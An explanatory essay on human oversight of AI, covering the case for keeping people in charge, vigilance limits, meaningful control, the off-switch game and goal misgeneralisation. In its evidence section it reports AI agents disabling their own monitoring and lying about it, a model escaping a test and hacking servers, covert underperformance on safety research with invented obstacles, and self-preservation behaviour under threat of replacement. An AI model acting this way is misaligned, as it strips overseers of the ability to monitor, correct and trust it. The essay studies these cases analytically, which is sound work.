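# Human oversight of AI when people must set the goals and catch catastrophes the AI did not anticipate

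## The case for keeping people in charge, and the objection to it

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system, judge what it does, and can correct or stop it. Lawmakers rely on it heavily. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites Ben Green's analysis of 41 policy documents from around the world, which found calls to limit fully automated decisions and leave room for human discretion. Among businesses, Goldman Sachs uses human "checkers" on sensitive work because AI models' output is probabilistic, according to Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025).

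Oversight has become harder with the spread of AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take many steps towards a goal they are given, without a person directing each step. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, uses the driverless taxi as an example. The passenger names a destination and leaves every turn to the car, which must also avoid accidents with no time to consult anyone. The taxi is useful because it doesn't need instructions for each action, but this autonomy also means a loss of human control.

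People commonly oversee such a system in one of two ways. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. For example, an office agent drafts a customer's refund, but no money moves until an employee clicks "send". With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as a driver does on a motorway with cruise control and lane-keeping switched on.

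### The argument

Writers on AI tend to give the case for keeping people in charge in fragments. Assembled, it runs like this:

1. AI systems do not choose their own purposes.
2. Someone therefore has to choose purposes for them, and it ought to be people.
3. No goal, rule or test covers every situation that a system will meet.
4. People must therefore stay able to notice what nobody foresaw, and to intervene.

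Daily Philosophy's *Meaning Without Experience* states the opening premise: "Artificial intelligence has no purposes of its own." On this view, every system gets its purpose from human choices, including which training data developers use and which targets they optimise for.

Even if that is true, the conclusion that people *ought* to do the choosing needs a moral premise. Liu and Xu (2025) supply one in *Human-controllable AI*. They hold that people should set an AI system's central aims on the basis of social ethics and the common good, and should keep the final say over crucial choices, above all where life or social justice is at stake. For example, they think society should agree on whether a driverless car protects its passengers or the pedestrians in a crash, rather than leaving programmers to decide alone.

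The claim that no goal covers everything is the easiest to illustrate. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had broken out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked servers belonging to Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. OpenAI's preliminary explanation was that the model had pursued its goal excessively. *Scary AI hack?* (Jeong, 2026) compares the model to a robot vacuum cleaner that is ordered to leave absolutely no clutter in the living room and throws out the sofa, the television and the family pet. Jeong puts the greater fault on the manager who failed to specify the constraints. That seems fair, but few owners would think to tell a vacuum cleaner to spare the pet, and a list of all such constraints would be endless. Some will always be missing, and someone has to notice when a missing one starts to matter.

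In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) give a philosophical argument for keeping people in charge. They call large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current agents, "plot extenders". They argue that a model carries forward a course of action already set by its context, and cannot find the whole course absurd and reconsider it. A person whose plan keeps failing can step back and ask whether it still makes sense.

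If Archer and Suhendra are right, it seems natural for machines to carry out plans while people watch for the moment when continuing no longer makes sense. But their claim is about what people are capable of, and an overseer helps only by actually questioning the plan. Archer and Suhendra concede that people, too, can carry out other people's plans without thinking.

### The objection

Critics of human oversight can accept nearly all of this. Their quarrel is with the conclusion:

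1. Unforeseen failures are usually rare, and nobody can tell the overseer in advance what they will look like.
2. People are bad at watching for rare events, and worse when the system in front of them nearly always works.
3. An arrangement that counts on people to catch the unforeseen therefore gives them the task they do worst.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat monitoring as signal detection. The overseer searches a flow of information for signs of trouble and accumulates evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. They write that people are poorly suited to the long stretches of passive watching that oversight often involves. Reliable systems make this problem worse. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system performs well, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks, and a long run without bad consequences can produce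 what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about such ironies of automation in 1983.

It is also odd that firms often build an AI system because they want decisions that are in some respect better than those of human experts, and then have the same experts oversee it. Axios objected that the idea of a human in the loop assumes people make better decisions than AI, when sometimes they don't.

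The case for keeping people in charge shows that someone must be there to notice catastrophes, but the objection shows that we cannot assume that person will notice them. The objection gives no reason, however, for people to stop choosing goals, and it does not show that a machine would catch what people miss. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed, and they cite cases in which human operators did identify automated systems' errors.

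### Wiener's warning of 1960

The objection is much older than the systems it now concerns. Norbert Wiener raised it early, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in *Science*. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He disputed the comforting argument that a machine must always remain open to human interference because nothing comes out of it that people have not put in.

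Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy by reviewing past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. (Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, published a reply the same year.) Wiener granted that people may be able to understand any machine sooner or later, but he worried that a machine could finish its task before anyone understood its approach. Criticism would then come too late to change anything, as when a driver reacts too slowly to avoid hitting a wall. Wiener concluded that human understanding has to develop in step with the machine's performance to prevent disaster.

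Wiener also argued that human action depends on feedback. A person may be able to change a machine's course but have no grounds for doing so. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand up because the patient can no longer sense the body's position. With a machine that handles data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He also imagined a bottle factory with a program for maximum productivity. Its owner has the power to stop production throughout, but he goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier.

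In some cases, nobody can learn from experience. Wiener expected that militaries might use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. No one could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, since enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity, and the weapons would have changed in the meantime. It would have to train on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener was writing about the machine, but its supervisors would face the same difficulty because, as he noted, commanders also learn much of their strategy from war games.

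Wiener's examples are fables and thought experiments, apart from the checkers program, and he measured nothing. He wrote that if people cannot interfere effectively once a machine has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. The weaker the oversight, the better the goals must be. But part of the case for oversight was that no goal covers everything, so defenders of human control cannot fully rely on better goals to make up for weak oversight.

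### What makes oversight meaningful

The usual response is to ask for more than a human presence. Article 36, a non-governmental organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, according to Liu and Xu, and by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The word "meaningful" matters because an operator who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. Oversight is meaningful when it changes outcomes because the overseer has the information, time, skill, authority and motive to act.

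Sterz and colleagues, who treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, turn this into four conditions. They start from the idea that oversight exists chiefly to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that:

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, and one that malfunctions does not count. For a tool that ranks university applicants, the freedom to disregard the ranking may be enough.
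- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow through. Exhaustion can destroy this, and so can boredom. If watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails.
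- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees an admissions system could use the override to do harm.

Wiener's bankrupt factory owner had causal power without epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues do not treat time as a separate condition, but they list time pressure among the things that undermine the four conditions. A few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and an override available only for a split second is hardly an override. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues leave open where the threshold lies, which is a gap for anyone who has to certify a particular system.

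Their definition also affects who can be blamed. On their account, a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if he or she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A company that asks someone to monitor a screen without the information to judge what is on it has therefore not made that person morally responsible, whatever the job description implies.

Sterz and colleagues examine the individual overseer, while the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven examine the whole arrangement of people and machines. Their 2018 paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposes two necessary conditions for such control. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts around it, so that its behavior would change to match if either were different. They illustrate a failure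 of tracking with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave good results, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them accountable for its effects. For example, a weapon's programmers might know its limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Even if they all mean well, the condition is not met, because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

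Meaningful control in this sense does not always require a person at the moment of action, because the system may track the reasons of a designer or a legislator. Such control also does not guarantee good goals. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is culpable because of that control.

Tracking is hard to check for unforeseen events. Engineers can test a classifier on huskies in the snow only once somebody has thought of that case. An unanticipated event is one that neither the training and tests nor the designers' rules provided for, so nobody will have checked whether the system tracks the right reasons there. The field also hasn't settled on which conditions meaningful human control requires. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of the medical literature, found frequent mentions of tracing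 (17) and tracking (12) but no consistent picture of which conditions are essential.

### Control before the harm, oversight after it

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes between "control" and "oversight", which many writers use interchangeably. It uses "control" for measures taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, such as a software limit that blocks an action. Oversight either takes place after the fact, as in an audit of last month's decisions, or belongs to policy and governance. It detects failures, repairs them, or creates incentives to avoid future ones.

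The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood themselves recognise "active oversight", in which a person watches in real time and triggers a control when something goes wrong. They also describe an automated production line with a human quality inspector, which a manager could describe either as a machine with an overseer or as one larger system with a human in the loop. Most of the literature uses "human oversight" for the whole range. Gaube and colleagues, for instance, include a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, a developer who watches for gradual declines in the system's performance, and a compliance officer who orders retraining.

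The distinction between oversight and control is still useful because it shows which safeguards can work against a catastrophe. A bank that discovers a fraud in time can reverse the payment. When nobody can undo the harm, after-the-fact oversight can at best protect against the next case, and Manheim and Homewood judge it insufficient for preventing loss of control over AI systems. Control requires either defining in advance what the system may do or having a person judge its actions immediately. An unanticipated event may well fall outside the advance definition. Control then depends on immediate human judgment, which is what the objection challenges and which some systems do not allow at all. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise. AI-written changes to complex software are hard to supervise because even the software's own developers often do not understand what a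 change will do.

Manheim and Homewood consider the ability to detect failures essential to any form of oversight. They warn that a person whose job is to approve a computer's predetermined decision only makes an automated process look overseen. Gaube and colleagues describe the same danger as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

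### Three separate questions

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define being in control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or "set and get goals" for short. Achieving goals requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening. Someone can have the authority to set a goal without having such a loop, so the phrase "people must stay in charge" can conflate at least three different questions.

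Who ought to set the goals is a moral and political question. Liu and Xu answer that people should, through social agreement. Evidence that bored operators miss alarms does not refute this answer, but the problem of missed alarms remains even if they are right.

Who actually shapes an AI system's goals is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from who should shape them. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton says that AI systems currently mainly pursue the goals people give them, but that they may derive subgoals, or intermediate aims that serve the original goal, and that some of these could be hostile to people. If he is right, the premise that AI systems do not choose their own purposes needs qualifying, even when a person wrote the instruction.

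Catching failures requires ability, and who or what has that ability may vary from task to task. It could be a trained person, an automated check, both together, or nobody. Having the right to set a goal doesn't make someone better at noticing when its pursuit goes wrong. For example, the passenger in a driverless taxi should choose the destination but is poorly placed to prevent a collision on the way.

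## Whether an AI system's goals come only from people

The case for keeping people in charge starts from the premise that AI systems do not choose their own purposes. Arthur Samuel gave that premise its classic defence in *Science* on 16 September 1960, in his reply to Wiener. Samuel knew from his own checkers program that a learning machine could surprise its programmer. He still denied that it had a will. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the key passage, which runs roughly like this:

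1. Apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in.
2. The "intentions" a machine seems to have are therefore the programmer's, or else subsidiary intentions that the machine derives from them by following the programmer's rules.
3. The machine can do none of this until someone has instructed it how to proceed.
4. Anyone who disagrees must believe in magic, or believe that human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

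Samuel (1981) still defended this position two decades later, in comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers. Wiener had written in that paper that machines were dangerous because they embodied human stupidity and shortcomings, not because they had any independent will. Samuel replied that this conclusion was still valid, even though computers had become far more complex since then. He called Wiener's later warnings an "almost paranoid obsession".

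Samuel's argument allows for surprise. A checkers program may sacrifice a piece in a way its programmer never imagined. But the programmer asked for wins and wrote the rules for finding moves, so the sacrifice counts as a subsidiary intention. The argument depends almost entirely on those rules. If nobody specified how a machine gets from its assigned goal to the aims it acts on, the second step of the argument fails, even if nothing magical happens inside the machine.

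### Three meanings of "setting a purpose"

Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI agent to shorten the waiting list for knee surgery. "Setting the purpose" could mean any of these:

- Being the origin of the goal. The wish for a shorter list began with the manager.
- Choosing the subgoals. The agent might try to fill cancelled appointments faster, or it might strike off patients who don't answer a text message.
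- Having the authority to decide what is worth pursuing. The hospital's board may hold that a short list matters less than treating the people in most pain first.

Samuel's checkers program raised no difficulty because Samuel had all three roles. He wanted the program to win, wrote its procedure for choosing moves, and decided what it was for, which nobody disputed was his right.

A sufficiently capable AI system could develop its own goals as well as pursue those people set. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) borrow a scale with three levels of autonomy: achieving set objectives, adapting to changes in the environment, and developing objectives of one's own. They argue that no AI system should operate at the top level without responsible human oversight. Because the scale measures ability and not permission, a system that reached the top level would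 not thereby gain the right to impose its objectives on, for example, a hospital.

### What changes when a system learns its behaviour

Developers shape a large language model's behaviour through training rather than writing it by hand. They first train the model to imitate text that people wrote, then adjust it, typically with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

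An AI system can acquire goals both when it learns to imitate people and when it is trained on human feedback. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* says that a model that learns to imitate people also learns something about being goal-directed, because many of the people who wrote the text were expressing goals, some of them bad. LawZero is the non-profit of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio (2026) uses the term "implicit agency" for the resulting goal-directed behaviour, which the designers never specified. The paper's introduction explains that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make this worse because it rewards outputs for their effect on the people who evaluate them.

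Self-preservation is the standard example of a goal that people did not give an AI system. Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)* quotes a note in which Bengio writes that "nobody gives the system that survival goal". He suggests that it might appear anyway because staying in operation helps achieve almost any other goal, and because self-preservation is a pervasive theme in the text that models learn to imitate. Bengio told the World Economic Forum (2026) that models have shown "all kinds of bad behaviours" in experiments where the information available to them showed that a newer system would replace them.

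Training can also produce a wrong goal when the data contain nothing harmful and the reward is sensible. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. For example, a developer might train a delivery robot in office buildings where the post room is always next to the lift. The robot earns a reward for each parcel that reaches the post room, which is what the developer wants. But taking parcels to the lift earns the same reward in every training building. In a new building with the post room upstairs, the robot may steer skilfully around the furniture and leave the parcels by the lift. It has kept its abilities but applied them to a goal that nobody chose. Checking the robot in the original buildings would not have revealed this, because both goals led to the same behaviour there.

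A large model's possible goals are harder to list. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of a scenario about future AI systems, sets out competing hypotheses about which goals training instils. A model might acquire the goals in its developer's written specification. It might pursue reward itself, since "try to get reinforced" is arguably the strategy that training reinforces most. Or it might acquire proxies, which are aims that happened to go along with high reward during training. The forecast notes that the intended goals also tend to go along with high reward, so good behaviour in training is weak evidence for which hypothesis is right.

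A defender of Samuel could reply that programmers specify the rules of the training procedure. They do, and people also choose the data and the rewards, so people still cause the system's goals. But causing goals is different from setting them. Parents and teachers cause much of what a child grows up to want, and few people would say that they set the adult's purposes. Samuel's argument was reassuring because the programmer had specified the intentions in advance and could, in principle, look them up, which a developer who has instilled a goal without knowing it cannot do.

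The claim that people choose the subgoals is harder to defend. Like Hinton, Bengio says that AI systems create their own subgoals, and he pointed out in another World Economic Forum interview that nobody can check every step an agent takes. These subgoals follow from the assigned goal and from what the model has learned about reaching goals, which no programmer wrote.

People keep the authority to set an AI system's goals even if the system learns goals they did not give it, because that authority does not depend on how the system works. If a hospital's agent turns out to have learned to prefer short lists over fair ones, the board has discovered a fault and still has the right to decide. "AI systems have no purposes of their own" can therefore be a reasonable statement about who is entitled to decide but a poor prediction of what a system will do.

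### Why a fixed objective is itself a danger

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the best-known AI textbook, worries about the goals people intend to give AI, rather than the unintended ones discussed so far. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes the "standard model" of AI as a machine that receives an objective from people and chooses the actions it expects will best achieve it. Russell thinks this model is unworkable outside artificial settings such as a chessboard, because people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly.

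A small calculation shows why an incomplete objective can do more harm than expected. Suppose a system must split 10 units of a resource between two uses, x and y. People care about both, and each extra unit of either matters less than the one before, so they value a split at √x + √y. The person writing the objective forgets about y and tells the system to maximise √x.

| Units for x | Units for y | System's score, √x | Value to people, √x + √y |
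|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The system picks x = 10, which is worth 3.16 to people, when an even split would have been worth 4.47. It takes even the last unit, without any hostility towards y, because its objective gives it no reason to leave y anything. That unit raises its score from 3.00 to 3.16 but lowers the value to people by 0.84.

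The table also shows why greater ability increases the damage. Starting from an even split, a weak system that shifts only one unit does almost no damage, while a better optimiser with the same objective takes everything. An objective may therefore be harmful in a strong system even though a trial with a weak one gave little warning.

Russell's real-world example is the software that selects content on social media. Its objective is typically to maximise clicks or something similar. It can do that by showing people what they like, or by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell argues that the algorithms learn to change people in this way. He says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation, and that link is hard to establish.

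Russell also expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire resources and defend itself against interference, since an interruption would leave the objective unachieved. This would make it harder for human oversight to make up for badly chosen goals. A system that values only √x would treat a person who tried to rescue y as an obstacle.

### LeCun and Bengio on whether to build in goals

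Bengio and Yann LeCun, two founders of modern AI who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, drew opposite lessons from these problems in 2026. By LeCun's account, Bengio said at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, on the model of an idealised scientist. LeCun replied in a post that he disagreed with the whole premise and did not think any system could do anything useful without an objective. The blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces his post.

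LeCun wants systems that "can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", within safety guardrails that they must also obey by construction. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss the mechanism this would need. The system learns a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and a possible action. A person specifies a target state, and the system searches for a sequence of actions that the model predicts will lead there. LeCun expects people to remain the "boss" of such systems even when the systems are better at solving individual problems, much as a PhD supervisor directs a brilliant student.

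This design would, in effect, make Samuel right, because the goal would come from a person and the subgoals from a search procedure that engineers had written. The world model would still be learned, so its predictions could be wrong. The design also wouldn't correct an objective that omits y. A system built so that it must maximise √x will reliably choose x = 10. LeCun would say that guardrails should prevent this, and a rule that y must receive at least 5 units would solve the problem. But anyone who thought of that rule could have put y into the objective. According to The Decoder, LeCun thinks that how well a machine's morality matches ours will depend on how people define the goals and guardrails, which Russell thinks people cannot do completely.

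Bengio's alternative, the Scientist AI, is built around a "Predictor" that estimates probabilities. Two features of its training are supposed to keep it from acquiring goals. First, as *AI Safety* (2026) explains, the training data would record a company's statement that its product is safe only as evidence that the company said so, and the Predictor would estimate separately whether the product is safe. Likewise, a sentence announcing a plan to destroy the world would be recorded as a fact about its author, not as a plan for the Predictor to adopt. Second, Bengio proposes that the consequences of using a prediction should never count towards the Predictor's training score, so that training does not reward it for steering events with its forecasts.

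LeCun has a point when he says that every useful system has an objective. The Predictor has one too, since it is trained to give accurate probabilities. Bengio wants to remove only preferences about how the world turns out. A weather forecaster, for example, can care about being right without caring whether it rains.

But people rarely want only forecasts. To get anything done, somebody must connect the Predictor to other software that proposes actions, and Bengio acknowledges that his guarantees do not rule out its use inside an agent. In *AI Safety*'s example, the surrounding software might propose installing a software patch, and the Predictor would forecast the consequences. Somebody must still decide which consequences are bad and what probability of them is too high, and that person could leave out y again. If the design works, its advantage is that people would know where to look for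 the goal, and an honest forecast might reveal that y was about to receive nothing. Bengio supports this with a formal argument about how such a Predictor would behave, which assumes that the training works as he intends.

LeCun and Bengio agree more than their exchange suggests. Both think that large language models are unsafe, and both blame the imitation of human text. LeCun says that these models have no objectives, whereas Bengio thinks that they pick up hidden ones through imitation. In both of their designs, people would set the goals deliberately.

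### Evidence from current models

Today's commercial agents follow neither design, so their behaviour tests how much of Samuel's argument still holds. OpenAI published two relevant reports in autumn 2026.

The October report described two agents that weakened the company's systems for detecting misbehaviour. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent suppressed automatic alerts to the security team while carrying out a repair. It based this on an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching the company's chat history. The other agent was moving a program and removed its monitoring to make the result match a reference version, then told the user that it had not done so. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and quotes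 OpenAI's statement that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards.

In both cases a person set the task and the agent tried to complete it, which fits Samuel's view. However, nobody had written a rule that "send no messages" covers security alerts; the agent interpreted the instruction that way. Nor had anyone authorized an agent to decide that matching a reference version mattered more than keeping a monitor. The employees set the task, but not everything the agents did to complete it.

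The incidents do not show that the agents wanted to escape supervision. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI is still trying to determine whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring, and that the company said it had no satisfying explanation. One way to tell could be to check how the agents' mistakes affect supervision. An agent that merely reads instructions too broadly should sometimes misread them in ways that leave it more closely supervised. If the misreadings mostly loosen supervision, overzealousness is a poor explanation. Two cases are far too few to judge, particularly since OpenAI went looking for cases of this kind.

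Broader counts don't establish the agent's motive either. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for sessions in which a coding agent weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. It found severe cases in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from the SWE-chat collection and in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from a collection from the research organisation Transluce. The gap suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting.

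Persistence may also conflict with restraint. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) observes that persistence helps models solve difficult problems and also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, partly because the model could continue a task without asking permission. The model had also become better at finishing tasks. Training that rewards an agent for getting past obstacles may well teach it to treat a safeguard as another obstacle, although OpenAI has not shown that this happened with Astra.

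The November report, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, is harder to reconcile with Samuel, because here the model did less than people asked. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that when GPT-6 Astra worked on AI safety, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. To test this, they built pairs of coding tasks, with one version that looked like safety research and another that looked like research to make AI more capable. The two versions had the same technical content and differed only in names, comments and documentation, as the Chinese news site IT之家 explains in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

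OpenAI then removed groups of runs to see what accounted for the gap. Without the runs in which Astra openly refused, the gap was still 5 percentage points. It was 4.7 points after the researchers also removed runs in which the model's written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points when they removed every run with even a brief expression of ethical doubt. The gap therefore seems related to ethical doubt, but the doubt may not cause it. The runs that contain doubts may also be the ones on the most alarming-looking tasks, so removing them would remove those tasks too.

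Nobody at OpenAI asked for this behaviour. The gap was almost zero at the start of reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points during training. IT之家 also reports that one of the automated graders tended to favour covert underperformance over both open refusal and full completion, although OpenAI could not establish that the grader caused the problem. If it did, this would be an unusually clear example of people giving a model a goal unintentionally, by building a grader that rewarded something they had not noticed.

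People disagree about how sinister this is. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* collects several reactions. An OpenAI employee known as "roon" thinks the model is uncomfortable with jobs such as training other models to misbehave, and sees no grand scheme to thwart safety work. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, suggests that safety research resembles the requests models learn to refuse, but not closely enough to trigger a refusal. OpenAI found that telling the model to be careful widened the gap by 50%, which fits both explanations. The company also found no evidence in the model's reasoning of a strategy to obstruct safety research, though it could not rule out motives that don't appear there.

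Probably the most important objection came from the AI researcher Neel Nanda, who said that an aligned model would just have told the user it did not want to help. An open refusal leaves the decision with people, who can explain the purpose of the research, use another model, or conclude that the model's objection is a good one. A model that quietly does poor work in effect decides which research deserves effort, and the researchers may conclude that a sound idea has failed. Whether or not Astra has anything worth calling a purpose, it acted as though it partly held the third role, authority.

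OpenAI's accounts of the Hugging Face hack show how the meaning of "goal" can shift. OpenAI first explained the hack by saying that the model had pursued its goal excessively, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

### The off-switch game

If people cannot state their goals completely, and training may add goals they never stated, systems that accept correction would help. Russell proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do.

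A system that is uncertain about what people value has a reason to listen to them only if they can supply evidence about it. In the example of the 10 units, suppose the system thinks it equally likely that people value √x alone and that they value √x + √y. If it can learn nothing more, it should maximise the average of the two, √x + ½√y, by choosing 8 units for x and 2 for y. It then behaves just like a machine with a fixed objective, and the expected value is 3.54. If it can ask first, it will choose 10 and 0 when people value √x alone and 5 and 5 when they value both, which raises the expected value to 3.82. Russell makes the general point that a system can average its uncertainty away only when no further evidence about the objective is available.

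*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, applies this reasoning to shutting a machine down. A robot has a plan but does not know its value to people, U. It can act at once, which is worth the average of U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the plan and let a person decide. If the person knows U and permits the plan only when U is positive, the third option is worth the average of whichever is larger, U or 0. This is never worse than the other two, because the person chooses case by case while the robot must make one choice for all cases. It is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

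Suppose a plan is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 4 = 5. A perfect reviewer would approve the plan only when it is good, which would raise the expected value to 9. A robot that was certain of the +10 would see no benefit in review, which is why Russell regards certainty about the objective as the source of the danger.

Real reviewers make mistakes. Let h be the share of bad plans that the reviewer stops, and f the share of good plans that the reviewer wrongly blocks. Review is then worth

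9(1 − f) − 4(1 − h).

Acting with no review is worth 5 in this example. A careful reviewer with h = 0.8 and f = 0.05 raises that to 7.75, so review is still worthwhile if the delay reduces the value by less than 2.75. With h = 0.1 and f = 0.2, the value falls to 3.6. Even without any delay, review helps here only if h is more than 2.25 times f.

A robot that reasons this way defers because it expects deferring to produce better results, so if it comes to believe that its reviewer is careless, it has the same reason to go ahead alone. Its incentive to defer also weakens as it becomes more confident that it knows what people want, whether or not it is right. Russell's list of unsolved problems includes how to stop a machine from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. The result applies only to machines built to be uncertain in this way, and developers have no simple method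 for building that uncertainty into a model that learns its goals in training.

People may be entitled to make the final decision even when they decide badly. A doctor who overrules a patient's refusal of treatment does something wrong, whatever the expected benefit. But having that right does not help a reviewer, or the passenger in the driverless taxi, spot a bad plan.

The results change again when failures are rare and catastrophic. Suppose that only one plan in 1,000 is bad, but that it causes a loss of 40,000. Acting without review is now worth about −30, so the sensible alternative to review is to do nothing, which is worth 0. Using the careful reviewer is slightly better, at about 1.5. Using the careless one, who stops a tenth of the bad plans, is worth about −28. Even a reviewer who never blocked a good plan would have to stop just over three quarters of the bad ones to make running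 the system better than doing nothing. That reviewer would see an average of one bad plan in every 1,000 cases.

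## Why people miss rare failures

When only one plan in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer who has to stop three quarters of the bad plans is looking for something rare. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War. In some experiments, people continuously watch a display for a brief signal, much as a person on the loop watches a running system. In others, people inspect cases one at a time without a time limit, which is closer to the job of a person in the loop.

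### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they were highly trained and clearly motivated, yet they missed more of the blips on their screens as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he imitated the radar's sweep by projecting a thin line onto a white background. The line moved in regular steps, like a clock hand, and the observer had to report an occasional double jump. There were about 12 double jumps per half-hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, and a watch lasted two hours.

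Detection fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have found it in many experiments since. At least half of the loss usually comes within the first 15 minutes.

In the 1940s, Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline in vigilance. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate it, but urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. A company that responds to a missed failure by reminding its staff to stay alert is therefore relying on a measure that Mackworth found ineffective.

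Psychologists still disagree about what declines as people watch for rare signals. Observers might lose some of their ability to tell a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop watching for a while. Reluctance can be a reasonable adjustment, since newcomers overestimate how often signals come and become stricter once they learn how rare signals are. See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and concluded that a real loss of ability was common. Thomson and colleagues later objected that people in modern vigilance tasks make almost no false reports. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that this makes reluctance look like a loss of ability. Growing reluctance should reduce false reports as well as correct ones, but false reports can hardly fall when there are almost none.

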